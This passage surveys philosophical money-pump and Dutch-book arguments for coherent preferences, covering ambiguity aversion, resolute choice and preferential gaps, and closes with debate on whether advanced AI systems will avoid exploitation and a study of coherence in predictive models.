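When Elga conceded the point about his two bets, he noted that maximising minimum expected utility has a different drawback. It sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*) gives a more general argument that centres on a similar payment.

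Imagine two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first are red, and the proportion in the second is unknown to you. You are ambiguity-averse if you would rather bet on drawing red from the first urn than from the second, and likewise for black. Many people have these preferences, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both.

Elga and Gustafsson first show that some piece of news would end one of these preferences whichever way it turned out. In the urn case, the news is whether the two balls have the same colour. If you learned that they do, you would be indifferent between a bet on red from the first urn and a bet on red from the second, since each pays exactly when the other does. If you learned that the colours differ, you might like red from the second urn at least as much as red from the first, and then either answer would end your preference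 about red.

You might instead still prefer red from the first urn to red from the second after learning that the colours differ. Red from the first urn would then mean black from the second, and red from the second would mean black from the first. You would therefore prefer black from the second urn to black from the first, the reverse of your current preference. If you learned that the colours matched, you would be indifferent between the two bets on black. So whichever answer you got, you would lose your current preference about black.

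Say it is the preference about red. The agent holds a ticket that pays if the ball from the first urn is red, with a small fee attached, say 1 dollar. The exploiter proceeds as follows:

1. He offers to let her keep the ticket, without hearing whether the colours match, if she accepts a fee of 2 dollars instead of 1.
2. If she refuses, she hears whether they match. He then offers to swap her ticket for one on red from the second urn, with no fee.

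Whatever she hears, she will by then like red from the second urn at least as much as red from the first. Her own ticket also carries a fee, so she will swap. If she refuses the first offer, then, she will end up with a ticket on the second urn. But she now prefers the first urn, even with a fee of 2 dollars, so she pays the extra dollar. She could have kept the same ticket for a fee of 1 dollar by turning down both offers.

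The argument doesn't assume that she would choose rationally after a mistake. The problem is BI-terminating, because she has nothing more to decide once she pays at the start or swaps later. The proof by contradiction for the Upfront Money Pump therefore works here too.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and stay so when she learns something. They also assume that she then compares bets only by what they pay in the cases she hasn't ruled out. In their example, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number was 5 or 18, only what the tickets pay on those two numbers should matter to you. A defender of ambiguity aversion could deny this, but would have to explain why prizes that nobody can win any more should affect the choice.

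The targets include agents who maximise minimum expected utility. Foresight earned such an agent 5 on Elga's coin bets, but it can cost her money in this problem. This result counts against an earlier claim, noted by Elga and Gustafsson, from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that sophisticated choice would save ambiguity-averse agents from dominated choices.

The same thing can happen to an agent with exact probabilities who violates Independence, an axiom of expected-utility theory. Roughly, it requires that your preference between two prospects stay the same when you mix each of them with the same chance of a third. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, you prefer a million dollars for certain to an even chance of three million, but you prefer a one-in-three chance of three million to a two-in-three chance of one million. In Gustafsson's pump for such preferences,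 you hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of getting you into a second draw, where you have an even chance of three million. Before the first draw, the exploiter offers to leave you alone with the ticket for a small payment. If you refuse and reach the second draw, he will offer you a million for certain in place of the even chance, and you will take it. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing a two-in-three chance of one million, which you like less than your ticket even after the payment. So a sophisticated chooser pays to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing by refusing both offers. A myopic chooser would refuse to pay, since she would see only the same ticket at a higher price.

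## What exploitability proves about a rational agent

In 2002, Levi denied that a sure loss proves something is wrong with the person who suffers it, if the loss builds up over time. The academic with cyclic preferences, whose dean repeats every offer she refuses, pays him 60 dollars and ends up with the job she started with. Refusing all three offers would save her the money. But Levi points out that at the first stage she can only accept or refuse the first offer, because she can predict her later choices but not control them. She can't choose to refuse all three at the later stages either. So she never picks an option that is worse than another one open to her.

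The bettor at the races can turn down all three of her bets at once, and doing so dominates accepting them all. Levi concluded that a synchronic Dutch book can reveal irrationality but a money pump can't. The dean merely taxes the academic for her preferences. She could change them to avoid the tax, but Levi compared this to sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have. Changing them may sometimes be a good idea, but rationality doesn't demand it. Levi made the same objection to Skyrms's persistent bookie. The agent would be better off if she had never met the bookie, but she doesn't have that option.

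Gustafsson answers in *Money-Pump Arguments* that he is criticizing the agent's preferences, not her first choice, which may well be rational given what she prefers. She can't rely on herself to refuse every offer because her preferences are cyclic.

This answer needs two further principles. The first is that a rational agent who knows what is coming doesn't follow a plan that makes her pay for something if another available plan lets her keep it for free. A plan can count as available even if she can't make all its choices at once, though Levi thinks such plans are irrelevant. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation, so it doesn't matter whether she will ever meet such a dean.

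### If she could decide everything at the start

Rabinowicz accepted Levi's description of the cases. He had deliberately denied the agent control over her later choices because he thought an unavoidable loss was more worrying. In a 2006 paper, he changed the example so that the academic could decide on all three offers at the start, and her decision would settle what she did later, but she never looks at the problem that way. Refusing everything is now open to her in the same sense as it is to the bettor. Nothing prevents either from choosing it, but neither considers it. Levi then has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

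Levi responded in *How Adaptive Should Our Rational Preferences Be?* (2006), which Rabinowicz quotes. Levi says the academic's deliberation is irrational if she could choose among all eight paths through the offers but thinks only about the next step, even if the paths she ignores are no better. The same goes for the bettor. If Levi is right, these schemes count only against disunity and give nobody a reason to obey the probability axioms or get rid of a preference cycle.

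Rabinowicz thinks this standard is too demanding, since almost every choice has more detailed versions that people never think about. Even a unified agent would fail it, because she compares whole packages and ignores the simpler option of accepting one particular bet.

Rabinowicz proposes two weaker conditions. The options an agent considers should be exhaustive, so that she is bound to take one of them. And if she considers an option that other available options dominate, she should also consider at least one of those. He argues that a disunified agent can satisfy both conditions. She considers accepting or refusing the current offer, and these options are exhaustive. Refusing every offer dominates accepting every offer, but she is considering only whether to accept this one, and refusing every offer doesn't dominate accepting this one.

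This works at the races, where the bet on A, taken alone, gains 60 if A wins, while refusing every bet gains nothing. With Skyrms's bookie, whether it works depends on how we describe her option. Today's two bets, taken alone, would gain her 9 if E and A were both true, even without the bookie's small rewards. But if her option is to buy today and then make the later sale she expects to make, she loses money in every case, and refusing everything dominates it. In the pump with repeated offers, it is hard to describe her option without the later trades, because she accepts the first offer only after working out that it leads to x − 3ε. Refusing everything would leave her with x.

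The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published six years after *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, is a clear counterexample. The first offer is to pay ε and keep x, and accepting it ends the series. She then has x − ε, however we describe her choice. If she could have decided at the start to refuse all three offers, she would have kept x for free. Refusing all three dominates paying, which she does consider, so by Rabinowicz's own condition she should also have considered refusing all three, or something else that dominates paying.

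Rabinowicz's reply to Levi therefore fails in this case. He could go back to assuming that the agent has no control over her later choices, but then Levi's first objection applies again, because she had no better option.

The failure only slightly weakens the advice to be coherent if you decide piecemeal. That advice matters most to people who can't settle everything in advance, and they can have a good reason to avoid a sure loss even if incurring it isn't irrational.

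### Sticking to a plan

People can rarely make one irrevocable decision about offers that will arrive over several months. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a more practicable approach called resolute choice. A resolute agent considers all the results she could reach and adopts a plan that leads to one worth choosing. She remains free to break the plan at any step, but she keeps to it even when deviating would seem better if she considered that step alone.

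In his 2000 paper, Rabinowicz describes an agent in a money pump who plans to trade twice and stop at z − 2ε. When she makes the plan, she prefers x − 3ε, the result of a third trade, to z − 2ε, so you would expect her to make that trade too. Rabinowicz interprets McClennen as saying that her commitment to the plan changes how she evaluates the two outcomes, so she prefers z − 2ε by the time she is offered the third trade. In 2014, he instead interprets McClennen as saying that she keeps to the plan because it is a reasonable compromise between her earlier and later preferences.

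Resolute choice also works against Skyrms's bookie. The agent buys today's bets, collects the small rewards and refuses to sell later. But resolute choice gives no guidance to someone whose preferences form a vicious cycle, who finds none of the possible results choiceworthy.

Rabinowicz agrees that resolute agents escape exploitation, but he denies that rationality requires them to be resolute. Self-control over time is an ability people have to different degrees and can improve with practice. It is good to have, but whether a choice is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when she makes it. If she knows she would break a plan, she should take that into account. He suggests a compromise called wise choice, in which she considers only the plans she expects to carry out, so people with more self-control will have more plans to choose from.

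Rabinowicz compares an agent at different times to a married couple who share their property but trade independently. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, charging them each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or trades irrationally. They would do better if they coordinated, but Rabinowicz doesn't think either is irrational for failing to.

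The comparison fits an agent who violates Reflection, since she distrusts her later judgement much as a wife might distrust her husband's. It fits the academic less well, because her preferences never change. Rabinowicz notes this difference himself.

### Should past options count?

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice is no defence of cyclic preferences. His money pumps rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. Suppose a resolute academic has reached the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump. She planned to keep x, but she can now swap it for y, which she prefers. On this principle, her earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse.

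The agent might act against her preference. Gustafsson replies that her preferences already include everything she cares about, so acting against them would be irrational. One could object that following the plan leaves her better off than never adopting it would have. But that comparison no longer matters at the last offer, where the alternative to following the plan is y.

Or perhaps adopting the plan made her stop preferring y to x. In that case, she escaped the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which hardly shows there was nothing wrong with them. She might instead care about keeping to her plans, or about not being someone who paid for what she could have had for free. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about these things for their own sake. Whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply, and an opportunity she has already lost is a sunk cost.

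He also argues that if adopting a plan changes her preferences, then adopting it is an extra option that the original problem didn't contain. We could add the option but make it so unattractive that she wouldn't take it. Rabinowicz had already considered a similar objection in 2000, and replied that it would be right if choosing and following a plan were a single decision, but a resolute agent "is not a robot" and has to decide again at every step. That is a fair answer to the charge of changing the problem, but it doesn't explain why she would decide to refuse y.

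An agent whose preferences have gaps can more easily take past options into account. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either one, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, so she must have a preferential gap. This violates Completeness, an axiom of expected-utility theory.

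Suppose you offer her the egg. If she turns it down, she can have either the album or the egg with a dollar less. Nothing in her preferences rules out refusing the egg and then taking the egg with a dollar less. But she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After refusing the egg, she will then choose the album. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar less to the album.

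Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which you follow your plan unless you prefer to break it. He doesn't think it's irrational to follow this rule, but he doesn't think it's irrational to break the plan either. An agent with preferential gaps is therefore free to protect herself, even if rationality doesn't require her to.

EJT proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against her preferences, provided that she knows the offers in advance, can use backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences doesn't meet the last condition. In the Upfront Money Pump, once she has refused x − ε, the policy stops her from taking z, which she likes less than x − ε. Once she has refused z, it stops her from taking y, which she likes less than z. She keeps x without paying, but she has to turn down y, which she prefers to x. So Gustafsson's objection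 to acting against your preferences applies to her, but not to the woman with the album.

### Which arguments give better advice?

Rabinowicz's conditional recommendation from these arguments gives people a practical reason to be coherent, though other reasons can outweigh it. He agrees with Levi that it would be unreasonable to put avoiding the tax above everything else, especially when it is sometimes reasonable to violate the constraint, as with Reflection.

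Rabinowicz reverses Levi's ranking of the arguments. He thinks that arguments about offers made over time give people stronger reasons to be coherent than arguments about offers made all at once. You can usually consider several bets together when they are offered at the same time, but settling a series of future choices is much harder, because you may not be able to control what you choose later.

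The two kinds of disunity also differ in whether careful thought protects the agent. The bettor at the races loses only if she ignores the other bets while she considers each one, which Rabinowicz calls wearing "artificial blinkers". The academic can think carefully about every later offer and still lose. Rabinowicz regards disunity at a single time as a theoretical construct, but disunity over time as "a fact of life". The classic Dutch book for the probability axioms is therefore less compelling than the newer arguments.

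The strength of the practical reason also depends on how likely you are to meet an exploiter and how hard it would be for you to become coherent.

### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

These practical questions matter for an argument about advanced AI, which Bales (2023) reconstructs roughly as follows in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Any agent that violates one of the four axioms of expected-utility theory will accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. AI systems with roughly human abilities or better won't be exploitable, because so much work will go into making them competent. They will therefore satisfy the axioms, which means they will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

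Bales rejects both premises. He points out that nobody has found a true exploitation argument for the Continuity axiom. He also doubts that AI systems will avoid exploitation completely. A weakness does no harm unless someone can find and use it, and a person who wants to cheat an AI system could just lie to it. Removing every weakness would take computation and effort that could go into other abilities. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. Bales accepts the weaker claim that AI systems will face some pressure to approximate expected-utility maximisers, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

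EJT objects to the first premise. No theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, and an AI system with preferential gaps could protect itself with the policy about past options. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for Completeness works as a prediction of behaviour, but he doesn't defend this in detail.

What a system will do can differ from what is rational. Gustafsson can call preferences irrational because of a money pump that nobody will ever build, but we can learn little from such a pump about how AI systems will behave. A system might also follow a policy that protects it from sure loss even if rationality doesn't require it.

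*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) tests existing models for a kind of coherence closely related to Reflection, in which a model's current prediction matches the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. On eight datasets, exact Bayesian methods showed no measurable incoherence. A neural network called TabPFN made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight, but on every classification dataset it was at least ten times as incoherent as an approximate Bayesian method that was generally less accurate.

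A separate simulation compared two formulas for choosing which data to collect. The formulas always agree for a coherent model, but for eight approximate models they disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. The loss from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was, not on how incoherent it was.

Reason and colleagues also prove that incoherence makes a Dutch book possible, but they assume an agent that will buy or sell any contract at its own fair price. A model can be incoherent by their measure without trading this way. The agent they assume is disunified, and one that considered all the contracts together could refuse them.
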